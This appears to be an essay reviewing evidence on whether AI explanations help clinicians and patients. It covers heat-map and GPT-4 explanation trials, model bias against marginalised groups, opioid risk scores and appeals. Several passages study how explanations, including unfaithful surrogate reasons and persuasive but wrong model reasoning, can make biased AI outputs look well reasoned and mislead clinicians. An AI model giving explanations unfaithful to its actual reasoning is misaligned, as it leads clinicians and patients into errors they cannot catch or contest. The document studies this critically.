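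Recognising a biased output from its explanation takes several steps. A clinician who sees bright patches over the bones has to know that the patches show what influenced the score, that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and that a model might be reading the patient's age from it. Then the clinician has to trust that reasoning over a high score. Jabbour concluded that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The COPD bias was even harder to recognise, because a filter, like a type of scanner, has no location for a map to highlight.

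Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. This follows from the design, since all three biases raised scores. According to the registration, as copied by Syfrah, a site that tracks clinical trials, a heat map appeared only when a score was above 50. The experiment therefore tests whether the maps expose false alarms, but not whether they expose missed disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a model that learns to underestimate heart failure in women because doctors have underdiagnosed it in them. Such a model would give a woman with heart failure a low score, and under this experiment's rule her clinician would see no map.

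The clinicians were also answering a web survey, their median age was 34, and they saw only three outputs from the biased model. On a ward they would be busier, but they might learn over several months that the model predicts pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80.

### Radiologists who did better with heat maps

The best evidence in favour of heat maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. All the radiologists saw the same score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heat map. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on X-rays with a lesion and the success rate on those without.

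| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The 4.7-point gain is statistically significant, and the participants had an average of 13.5 years in radiology. Heat maps did not help them find more lesions. The first two rows imply that radiologists reported a lesion in roughly 32% of the clear X-rays when they had only the score, and in 23% when they also had the map. This reduction is a real benefit, because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

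The last row shows the opposite effect, with radiologists overruling fewer of the model's mistakes when they had heat maps. Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations partly by quoting this paper's statement that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That statement is not true of the radiologists, but it is true of the paper's other experiment, in which 48 factory workers inspected circuit boards and overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs with heat maps and 86.4% without.

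The figure for wrong outputs is uncertain, however. Judging by its published success rates, the model misclassified only five of the 50 X-rays (two missed lesions and three false alarms), and the paper reports no significance test for the difference in how often radiologists overruled it. The safest reading is that heat maps made radiologists agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

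If the rates in the table held elsewhere, heat maps would raise the share of correct decisions when the model was right in more than about 42% of cases, and lower it when the model was right less often. Almost any model in clinical use is right more often than that on average, but a biased model may not be for the patients it is biased against.

Jabbour's team found a smaller benefit with the standard model, only 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest that clinicians in that experiment may have come to distrust all the models because they also saw biased ones and strange heat maps. This is plausible, but the tasks differed too. A lung lesion is a visible object in a particular place, whereas identifying the cause of respiratory failure requires the history and laboratory results as well as the X-ray.

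A heat map can also help by drawing the radiologist's attention to a suspicious spot. The radiologist then decides whether it is a lesion, and it hardly matters whether the model used that spot in its prediction. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the maps were faithful to the model.

### Faster agreement, right or wrong

Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that three radiologists had made by hand for a simulated AI, so the explanations could not have been faithful to any real model. They showed eight chest X-ray cases to 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The AI's advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half the physicians were assigned to see a box drawn around the important region, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

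When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. The box helped most with a broken rib, a small finding that is easy to overlook, where accuracy was 64% with the box and 46% with the comparison. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparisons. That difference was not significant, and the researchers warn that they had too few cases with wrong advice to draw a firm conclusion.

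Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds compared with 23 without them. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure called simple trust, meaning reliance without verification. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet physicians did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful or feel significantly more confident with them, so asking hospital staff would not have revealed the effect.

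No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

Physicians may be swayed even by advice they distrust. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes research that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi presented in 2020. Experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions as much as it did non-experts' decisions. Ghassemi also cited a study in which people caught fewer obvious errors from a model whose formula they could see than from a black box. If that carries over to medicine, over-reliance may be a problem for interpretable models as well as post hoc explanations.

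### Written reasons from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification of each, or a diagnosis reached through step-by-step reasoning.

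| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's explanation was wrong too. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, and it was also 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

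Part of that advantage may have come from better answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this second check excludes the cases in which AI help mattered most. Even so, it remains uncertain how much the reasons themselves contributed.

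In the last column, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with or without the reasoning. This does not support their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, four with the reasoning and five without. But it gives no sign that the reasoning made mistakes easier to spot or, more encouragingly, that fluent but wrong reasoning made them harder to spot.

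Radiologists followed the advice about as often when the medical content of the explanation was wrong as when it was right. Spitzer and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were faithful to what GPT-4 had computed, and GPT-4 is an old model by current standards. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but its explanations for them might be more persuasive.

### Why the results differ

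*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, published up to May 2025. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. This count gives a small survey the same weight as a large trial, but it rules out the simple claim that explanations help.

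Whether explanations help clinicians depends partly on how much room the model's output leaves for improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. Similarly, Chanda and colleagues (2024) found that dermatologists diagnosing melanoma were not significantly more accurate when the system's output came with an explanation, although they were more confident and trusted the system more.

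In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the model less when they saw an explanation for a wrong answer, which is how explanations are supposed to work. If explanations mainly increase agreement with the model, they will look helpful in an experiment with an accurate model and harmful in one with many planted errors.

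An explanation is most useful when the reader can check it against something. The factory workers could compare each circuit board with a picture of a faultless one. If the heat map marked a spot where nothing was missing, they could see at once that the model was wrong. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used a system that judged how far a cancer had spread. Explanations tied to visible lesions let them verify each lesion and catch local errors, but not check how the system used the lesions to assign a stage. Another format, which resembled clinical reasoning, won the most trust in interviews but took more mental effort. A SHAP chart offers much less to check. A clinician can confirm that the patient's lactate is high, but not that it should account for 8 percentage points.

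In general, expertise has no consistent effect on how much clinicians gain from AI. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which experts and non-experts gained about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts did. Experts tended to trust the advice less, and in two studies they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Lower trust protects them from bad advice but also means they benefit less from good advice. In an experiment on explanations by Prinster and colleagues, the effect of expertise depended on how much confidence the simulated AI expressed. Boxes around correct findings helped radiologists only when it expressed low confidence, and helped other physicians only when it expressed high confidence. The non-radiologists may have been persuaded by high confidence combined with a precise box, while the radiologists needed the box only when they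 were inclined to dismiss the advice.

Time pressure should make these problems worse, although few experiments have tested this directly. Wabro, in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* (2024), draws on interviews with software engineers in cardiology to argue that urgent care leaves too little time to detect a faulty explanation, so a well-designed black box might sometimes be safer than a worse-designed system with explanations. This is an ethical argument, not a measured effect. In one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and relying on the AI restored their accuracy to the level of colleagues without a limit, but such reliance helps only when the AI is right.

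Senoner and colleagues report that radiologists took about ten seconds per X-ray with or without heat maps, and present this as preserving productivity. The similar times also suggest that few radiologists stopped to question the map.

### Slowing the decision down

If explanations encourage clinicians to agree quickly with an output, one remedy is to slow them down. Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting clinicians so that they have to think. The software might make them wait thirty seconds before it shows its output, or record their own diagnosis first. It might also offer several possible diagnoses, so that they can't simply accept one.

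Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing steps, which prompt people to think about an AI's advice before accepting it, reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But the participants were lay people making decisions about meals. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that used such designs could expect complaints.

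The evidence from clinicians is thinner and less favourable. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared seeing the AI's recommendation before and after making an assessment, and clinicians performed better when they saw it before. That result concerns overall performance. Clinicians who commit first might reject more bad advice but also more good advice, and with an accurate model the lost good advice would matter more. Prinster and colleagues' experiment also suggests that looking first is not enough. Their physicians opened every X-ray before the advice appeared, yet when the advice was wrong, three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong too. The physicians did not have to write down a diagnosis beforehand, and doing so might have made them stick to it.

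In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it in most cases. The list was ranked, so they could still see GPT-4's top answer. An unranked list might work differently.

Showing clinicians the model's level of certainty has had mixed results. One study in the review found that it made them more accurate, but they did worse when the model was highly certain.

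Changing the wording of the advice may be more promising than explaining it. Adam and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians and lay people summaries of mental health emergencies, along with unexplained advice from a model biased towards sending the police to Black or Muslim men. When the model recommended an action, both groups followed the bias. When it only flagged a risk of violence and left the decision to them, their decisions stayed unbiased.

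### Results for marginalised patients

Experiments on AI advice can measure its effects on marginalised patients. Adam and colleagues compared decisions by race and religion, and Groh and colleagues (2024) compared diagnostic accuracy by skin tone. Groh and colleagues showed dermatologists and primary-care physicians photographs of skin disease with a model's suggested diagnoses. The suggestions made both groups more accurate, but widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin among the primary-care physicians. Both experiments tested a model's advice, not the effect of adding an explanation to it.

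The experiments leave open whether explanations help clinicians notice errors more often for some groups of patients than for others. Jabbour and colleagues built models that were wrong about older patients and patients with obesity, who face prejudice in medicine. Their main results combine these two biases with a third, triggered by an image filter, so they don't show whether heat maps protected one group better than another. Senoner, Prinster, Spitzer and their colleagues didn't break down their main results by patients' race, sex, income or disability.

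A suitable trial would not be hard to design. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 physicians were randomly assigned to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman with chest pain. They did not know that the researchers were interested in the difference. They then received AI assistance and could revise their decisions. If researchers also randomised whether the advice was right or wrong, and whether it came with an explanation, they could measure whether explanations make a mistake about the Black woman harder to notice than the same mistake about the white man. That design has eight groups, so it would need many more than 50 physicians.

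## Why might misleading explanations harm marginalised patients most?

The experiments with clinicians don't show whether a misleading explanation does more damage to marginalised patients than to others. The case that it does is an argument in four steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others:

| Step | Evidence so far | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Models make more errors for some groups of patients | Researchers have measured this in health care, for several kinds of model | Strong, though the worst-served group varies |
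| Explanations make some of those errors look well reasoned | Researchers have produced the effect in purpose-built tests, but have not measured how often it happens in care | Moderate |
| Clinicians then correct fewer of the errors | Experiments with clinicians give conflicting results | Weak |
| The patient's own objection carries less weight | Medical notes express more doubt about some groups, but there is no measurement of what an explanation adds | Strong for the doubt, missing for the explanation |

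### How the same explanation can do unequal harm

A hypothetical model makes 50 errors among 1,000 patients in group A and 100 among 1,000 patients in group B. Without an explanation, clinicians catch 60% of the errors in each group. A reassuring explanation that is equally misleading for everyone cuts that share to 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 50 | 100 |
| Uncaught without an explanation | 20 | 40 |
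| Uncaught with the misleading explanation | 30 | 60 |
| Added by the explanation | 10 | 20 |

In general, for a group of N patients,

extra uncaught errors = N × e × (c₀ − c₁)

where e is the model's error rate, c₀ is the share of errors that clinicians catch without the explanation and c₁ is the share they catch with it. If the explanation lowers the share equally in both groups, the extra harm is proportional to the error rate. Here it is twice as large in group B.

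Group B has twice as many uncaught errors as group A, both with and without the explanation. Adding the explanation widens the gap between them from 20 patients to 30. Whether it makes care more unequal therefore depends on whether one measures the ratio or the gap, but it harms more people in group B than in group A.

By the same arithmetic, group B benefits more when an explanation helps. If a good explanation raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, uncaught errors would fall by 10 in group A and by 20 in group B. Group B's higher error rate is therefore a reason to care about the quality of its explanations, but not to remove them.

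The ratio itself would get worse if the explanations were also less faithful for group B, or if clinicians listened less to its patients. Suppose patients' objections lead clinicians to correct half of the 30 remaining errors in group A, but only a quarter of the 60 in group B. That leaves 15 errors in group A and 45 in group B, so group B now has three times as many uncorrected errors as group A, up from twice as many.

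### Which patients get more wrong outputs

The best-known example of unequal error is a widely used algorithm that picked out patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) showed that it underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used predicted health care costs as a measure of need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their costs were lower than those of equally sick white patients. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, a better measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. They later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

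X-ray models have a similar problem. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a finding on their X-ray whom the model labelled as having none. In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

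These models missed disease more often in the underserved groups but generally raised fewer false alarms for them, so the errors leaned towards calling these patients healthy. In a system that decides who sees a doctor first, patients wrongly called healthy would wait longest.

The pattern differed in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates of underdiagnosis. That hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test data included very few people over 80. The pattern also depended on the measure used. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated how often patients the model had classified as healthy were in fact ill, the rate was lower for women than for men and lower for younger people than for older ones, because disease is less common in some groups, especially the youngest.

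Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels could reflect the biases of both. If doctors had missed disease more often in Black patients, some correct outputs would count as errors and some errors as correct, and the measured rates could be too high or too low.

Newer and larger models have not removed these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model's underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Outside imaging, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites work in which models predicting asthma attacks, psychiatric readmission and death in intensive care performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status.

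### When an error comes with reasons

An explanation can make a biased output look like ordinary medical reasoning, as in Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment. It can also lead people to trust a discriminatory model, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. The researchers deliberately created both situations, so the experiments show that explanations can have these effects, but not how often hospital patients encounter them.

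The evidence that clinicians then catch fewer errors is weaker. The radiologists tested by Senoner and colleagues overruled slightly fewer wrong outputs with heat maps than without, while the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did slightly better against biased models with them. Both differences could be due to chance, and both are much smaller than the drop from 60% to 40% in the hypothetical example.

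*Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022) repeats a warning that the risk from AI errors may be greater in poor communities because no local radiologist is there to reject a wrong result. A clinician there without radiology training might depend heavily on the software's explanation.

The argument also applies most clearly when a false alarm leads to harm, as when a model wrongly flags a patient as a likely drug misuser. Explanations usually accompany alarms, as the stars did in TREWS and the heat maps did in Jabbour's experiment. A patient whom a model wrongly classifies as healthy may never appear on a clinician's screen, in which case there is no explanation to mislead anyone. This probably happened to many Black patients whom the cost-based algorithm passed over.

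### Whose word counts

A patient can sometimes correct an error that the clinician has missed, but only if someone believes her. She may know that a past diagnosis in her record was a mistake, or that she never filled a prescription.

In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the name *epistemic injustice* to a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower". She described two forms. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about who the speaker is, for example when a doctor discounts a woman's report of pain because he believes women exaggerate. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks concepts for it or has ones that don't fit. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* gives Fricker's example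 of sexual harassment. Before the term existed, a woman might have had only words such as "flirting" for what a colleague was doing to her. Another example is postpartum depression. Until medicine recognised it, many women who had it felt ashamed because they thought they were failing as mothers.

The best evidence that clinicians believe some groups of patients less than others comes from medical notes. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) used language software to search 13 million notes by 12,027 clinicians in one US health system. They looked for phrases that cast doubt on a patient's honesty, such as "claims" or "insists", or ability to give a reliable account, such as "poor historian". They also looked for phrases that supported the patient's credibility, such as "good historian". The odds ratios below compare each group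 with white patients, after adjustment for age, sex, insurance, use of an interpreter, department, type of clinician, and diagnoses of substance use disorder or severe mental illness. A ratio above 1 means the phrase was more likely.

| Patients | Any doubt | Doubt about honesty | Doubt about ability | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
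| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Only 0.82% of the notes contained any of the doubting phrases. Beach and colleagues think this is an underestimate, because clinicians can express doubt in subtler ways that the software ignored. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* supports this view. It used a broader definition and found doubting language in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes, with more of it in notes about Black patients. Many of the words were traditional ones such as "denies" and "complains", which clinicians may not regard as insulting. A third hospital study, *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022), found that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having a negative description, such as "noncompliant", in their notes.

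None of these studies could check whether the patients were telling the truth, so some of the doubt may have been reasonable. Phrases about seeking drugs were also less likely in notes about Black patients than in notes about others, which goes against a simple account of prejudice. But every other doubting phrase that Beach and colleagues examined was more likely, and it is hard to see why Black patients would be so much worse at describing their own symptoms.

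Li, Parikh and Costa (2025), in *A critical look into artificial intelligence and healthcare disparities*, cite evidence that less literate patients ask fewer questions, and suggest that these patients may not challenge a questionable decision. Popoola and Sheppard cite similar work in which people from marginalised groups were less likely to dispute an algorithm's explanation because of their weaker social position. An auditor who counted complaints would then find few from the patients with the most reason to complain. Better explanations would not by themselves remove distrust because, as Popoola and Sheppard add, people who have experienced discriminatory software may have good reason to distrust even an accurate explanation.

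Some patients fear that AI will discount what they say. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, collected the views of 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. One was "very worried that the system will find my stories less credible". Others expected the AI to dismiss them because of an accent or imperfect English. But one participant, whose doctors had sometimes not taken her seriously because of her gender, thought that AI could help correct this if it did not learn the same bias from its training data.

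### Opioid risk scores

In the United States, software already influences whether doctors believe patients who ask for pain relief. States keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, called prescription drug monitoring programmes. Over 20 states have added NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product that turns a patient's records into scores for the risk of misuse or overdose.

*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) discusses the case of Kathryn, which the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired*. Kathryn had endometriosis, which caused severe abdominal pain that she could mostly control with opioid tablets. In July 2020, a hospital gave her opioids for a few days, then discharged her while she was still unwell. A member of staff mentioned how high some of her risk scores were. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her, and pharmacies turned her away. She eventually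 worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had probably raised the score, but she could not get her record cleared.

Pozzi's companion paper, *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), argues that clinicians treat such scores as markers of a patient's trustworthiness. This matters more for chronic pain than for a broken leg, because a doctor can confirm a break with an X-ray but may have little evidence of chronic pain beyond the patient's word.

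Bamboo Health says its scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them. Pozzi replies that doctors are under pressure to follow the scores, because those with a reputation for overprescribing can lose their licence to practise. In interviews that Pozzi quotes, one clinician kept the monitoring report secret from patients "as much as possible". Another would leave the room to check the report, then tell a patient who seemed to be lying, "It seems like you haven't been very honest with me". The interviews were about monitoring reports in general, so they don't isolate the effect of the scores.

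Pozzi accepts that a prejudiced doctor can do the same harm without software. A doctor with good grounds for disbelieving a patient does the patient no injustice. But the software reduces a patient's chance of a second opinion, because if one doctor unfairly disbelieves them and they try another, the next doctor will see the same score.

Pozzi also sees hermeneutical injustice here. Medicine has an established meaning for addiction, but the software applies its own standard of "high risk", which neither patients nor doctors can inspect or change. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, on whom Pozzi relies, says the makers judge the system by whether prescriptions fall, not by what happens to patients' pain. "High risk" may then mean little more than that a patient's prescriptions could be cut. This part of the argument is less convincing in Kathryn's case, because she understood her situation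 well and could explain it clearly. Nobody acted on what she told them, which is closer to testimonial injustice.

### Is the opioid score wrong more often for some patients?

Pozzi, following Oliva, lists several inputs that could disadvantage particular groups. People in rural areas travel further to a pharmacy, and people with complex illnesses see more doctors, yet the software may treat both as signs of "doctor shopping". Women report sexual abuse more often than men, so counting past trauma would raise their scores. Counting criminal records would raise the scores of minorities whom the police watch more closely.

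Some of these inputs are in dispute. Bamboo Health published technical documentation in September 2023, and Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from it. The documentation describes a basic logistic regression, which people could interpret if they had its weights. The inputs that Wang and colleagues list include opioid doses and the number of prescribers and pharmacies, but not trauma or criminal records. The concern about patients with several prescribers is therefore better supported than the concerns about trauma and policing, though outsiders cannot check whether the documentation is complete.

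Wang and colleagues trained their versions on California's prescription database and on a large set of insurance claims. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who really had the outcome. Bamboo Health had reported 0.75, but the rebuilt models reached only 0.01 to 0.32. Even at 0.32, about two in three flagged patients would not have had the outcome. The comparison is uneven because Bamboo Health's model predicted overdose deaths, while the rebuilt ones predicted either treatment for opioid addiction or a wider range of opioid-related harms. Wang and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can check whether NarxCare's scores are wrong, though they do not claim that they are. Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports discouraging results from the first outside evaluation of a rival score by Epic, a large supplier of medical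 records software.

These results describe overall accuracy. The most useful evidence on differences between patients is a 2021 study by Cochran and colleagues, which Hummel (2026) describes in *Privilege Under Review*. The study compared one of NarxCare's overdose measures with a standard questionnaire about drug use. Patients whom the measure flagged unnecessarily were more likely to report a disability, poor general health and severe pain. If that holds widely, the score casts suspicion on some of the people who most need pain relief.

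### What would a list of reasons add?

According to Pozzi, NarxCare gave users no explanation of how it reached a particular score. Kathryn's case is therefore evidence that an unexplained score can outweigh a patient's account, but it supports conclusions about explanations only by inference.

Suppose the screen had also listed "four prescribers, three pharmacies, high daily dose", all of which could be true. A doctor who might have questioned a number could then have seen what looked like a pattern of behaviour. Kathryn could not have denied the facts, so she would have had to persuade the doctor that there were innocent reasons for them. That is harder than denying a false statement and depends more on being believed. The clinician who confronted patients with the monitoring report was already using recorded facts in this way.

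The list could equally have helped her. If it had shown that one of the prescribers was a vet, she might have spotted the mistake quickly. But the list would have to be faithful and detailed, and she would have to see it. If it were unfaithful, she might spend weeks correcting the number of pharmacies when the dose had determined the score. Whether she could then force anyone to change the result would depend on her rights and the appeals process.

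Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, start from the absence of explanation. They argue that doctors cannot tell patients what they do not know themselves, so a patient deciding from a black-box output cannot give properly informed consent. They also consider it testimonial injustice to exclude patients as a source of knowledge about their own health. Their example is a model that recommends a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids it. They expect disadvantaged communities with little experience of AI either to trust it too much or to refuse it. Refusal would leave those communities even less represented in the data.

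Khan and Ewuoso's argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements to support it. It also doesn't directly apply to post hoc explanations. If the model had no information about the patient's faith, no account of its reasoning would reveal it, whereas a doctor could ask. Khan and Ewuoso recommend that patients help to set the standards for these systems, decide whether clinicians use AI in their care, and have a way to report problems. They would like black-box models to become interpretable but doubt that this would be enough.

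Their argument suggests that an unfaithful explanation poses a particular danger, although they do not draw this conclusion. A patient who gets no explanation knows that something is missing and can ask for it, but a patient who gets a false one may believe she has made an informed choice, and her doctor may believe it too.

### Is the explanation really to blame?

Much of the harm this argument describes would occur even without an explanation. In the hypothetical example, removing the explanation would reduce group B's uncaught errors from 60 to 40. Improving the model so that it made only 50 errors in group B would leave 30 uncaught, even with the misleading explanation. A hospital that could do only one of these should improve the model.

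A faithful explanation would not have fixed the cost-based algorithm either. It might have listed few hospital visits and low past spending as reasons for a low score, and these would have been the true reasons and looked sensible. The fault was the decision to predict cost, which no list of inputs would show.

Clinicians may also trust an output just as much without an explanation. NarxCare seems to influence doctors more through their fear of losing their licences than through any explanation of its output. Jabbour's biased models misled clinicians even without heat maps. If clinicians catch the same share of errors with and without an explanation, c₀ equals c₁ in the formula, and the explanation does no extra harm to anyone.

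Explanations have also exposed bias that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Ahsan and Wallace, for example, found that a language model associated Black patients with prison and drug use. Li and colleagues argue that explainable models let developers find and correct biases caused by limited training data. As with heat maps, however, a doctor with a single patient is less likely to recognise bias than a developer who can compare many cases.

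Hummel questions whether "injustice" is the right word without more evidence. On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a clinician who follows a score because he trusts computers too much may treat a patient badly without being prejudiced against her. Hummel adds that disbelief can be justified if, for example, a well-tested tool predicts addiction better than patients and doctors can. Giving their opinions less weight on that question would not obviously be unjust. Yet Hummel accepts that NarxCare is a case of epistemic injustice, because doctors have little choice but to use it and the evidence of its accuracy is poor. He also warns that demanding proof can be unfair to patients with conditions such as fibromyalgia, whose symptoms do not show up on standard tests.

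An accurate model might lead people to believe a patient they would otherwise doubt. If a woman's doctor dismisses her chest pain as anxiety, a high score for heart disease could get her the right test, and a clear list of reasons could make the score harder to ignore. The same authority that makes a wrong explanation dangerous would then help her. Whether marginalised patients gain or lose overall depends on how often the model is right about them, which a hospital can measure.

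## Can a patient use an explanation to contest a decision?

An explanation can help a patient overturn a diagnosis, a refused treatment or an insurer's denial, but only if it is true and reaches someone who can change the decision. European law now comes close to requiring a true explanation when software makes the decision by itself, but it gives patients a weaker right when a clinician decides with a model's help. The main US rules on medical AI don't entitle patients to an explanation of the model.

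### What a challenge needs

To contest a decision, a patient has to know that a model played a part in it. If her doctor keeps a monitoring report secret, as one clinician Pozzi quotes did, she may dispute the doctor's judgement when the mistake is in a database.

She also needs the real grounds for the decision and a standard to compare them with. The explanation "You live alone" is hard to contest unless she knows whether the insurer's rules count living alone for or against treatment. Sometimes medicine has no such standard. Goisauf and Cano Abadía describe a kind of opacity in which a system finds a pattern that current medical knowledge can't explain. The pattern may be real, but neither the patient nor her doctor can argue about whether it should count.

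Even with all of this, a patient's challenge can succeed only if someone can overturn the decision. A reviewer who sees the same score and has no authority to depart from it will probably reach the same result.

### How a false reason can defeat an appeal

Suppose an insurer uses a model to score how much a stroke patient would gain from rehabilitation at home, and pays for the therapy if the score is 50 or more. The score starts at 60. The model subtracts 20 if her record shows that she has nobody at home to help, and 5 if she walked less than 50 metres in her last test.

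One woman scores 35, and the insurer refuses to pay. Her record still lists her as living alone and walking poorly, but her daughter has moved in and her walking has improved. The refusal letter gives only the walking test as the reason. This reason comes from a surrogate model, which attributes most of the score to the walking test because patients who live alone also tend to do badly on it.

| What she corrects | New score | Result |
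|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | Refused |
| The walking test | 40 | Refused |
| Who is at home | 55 | Approved |
| Both | 60 | Approved |

The patient waits for a new walking test, sends in the result and loses again. The reviewer may now be more confident in the refusal, since the patient has answered the stated reason and still falls short. By the time anyone discovers the real reason, she may have missed the deadline for another appeal.

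Had she known the true reason, she could also have objected that living alone is a poor ground for refusing care. Someone with no help at home may need rehabilitation more than most. The rule would also count against recent migrants whose families live abroad, and a letter about walking tests gives them no reason to suspect it.

A counterfactual explanation would have served her better by showing that the score would have been 55 if a helper at home had been on record. The insurer could confirm that by running the model again.

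### What patients ask

*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current explanation methods do not answer many of the questions patients reasonably ask. A SHAP chart answers almost none of the likely questions the paper lists, which include what the AI advised, why the doctor followed that advice, which alternatives the doctor considered, where the AI gets its information and whether it is racially biased.

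Their argument starts from the purpose of an explanation, which is to tell a particular person something they want to know. A patient who asks why her ultrasound scan needs contrast may hear that contrast reflects sound waves more strongly. That is true, but she may have wanted to know whether her doctor suspects cancer.

They describe three concerns behind patients' questions:

- A patient facing a major decision wants to know how certain the diagnosis is. She needs the model's accuracy and the doctor's reasons for relying on it.
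- A patient who expected a different diagnosis wants to know why the doctor ruled it out. Ploug and Holm say most systems don't compare possible diagnoses in the way a doctor does, so an account of why the model chose one may not explain why it rejected another.
- A patient who suspects that something has gone wrong wants to be able to contest the result, which may require a second opinion as well as an explanation.

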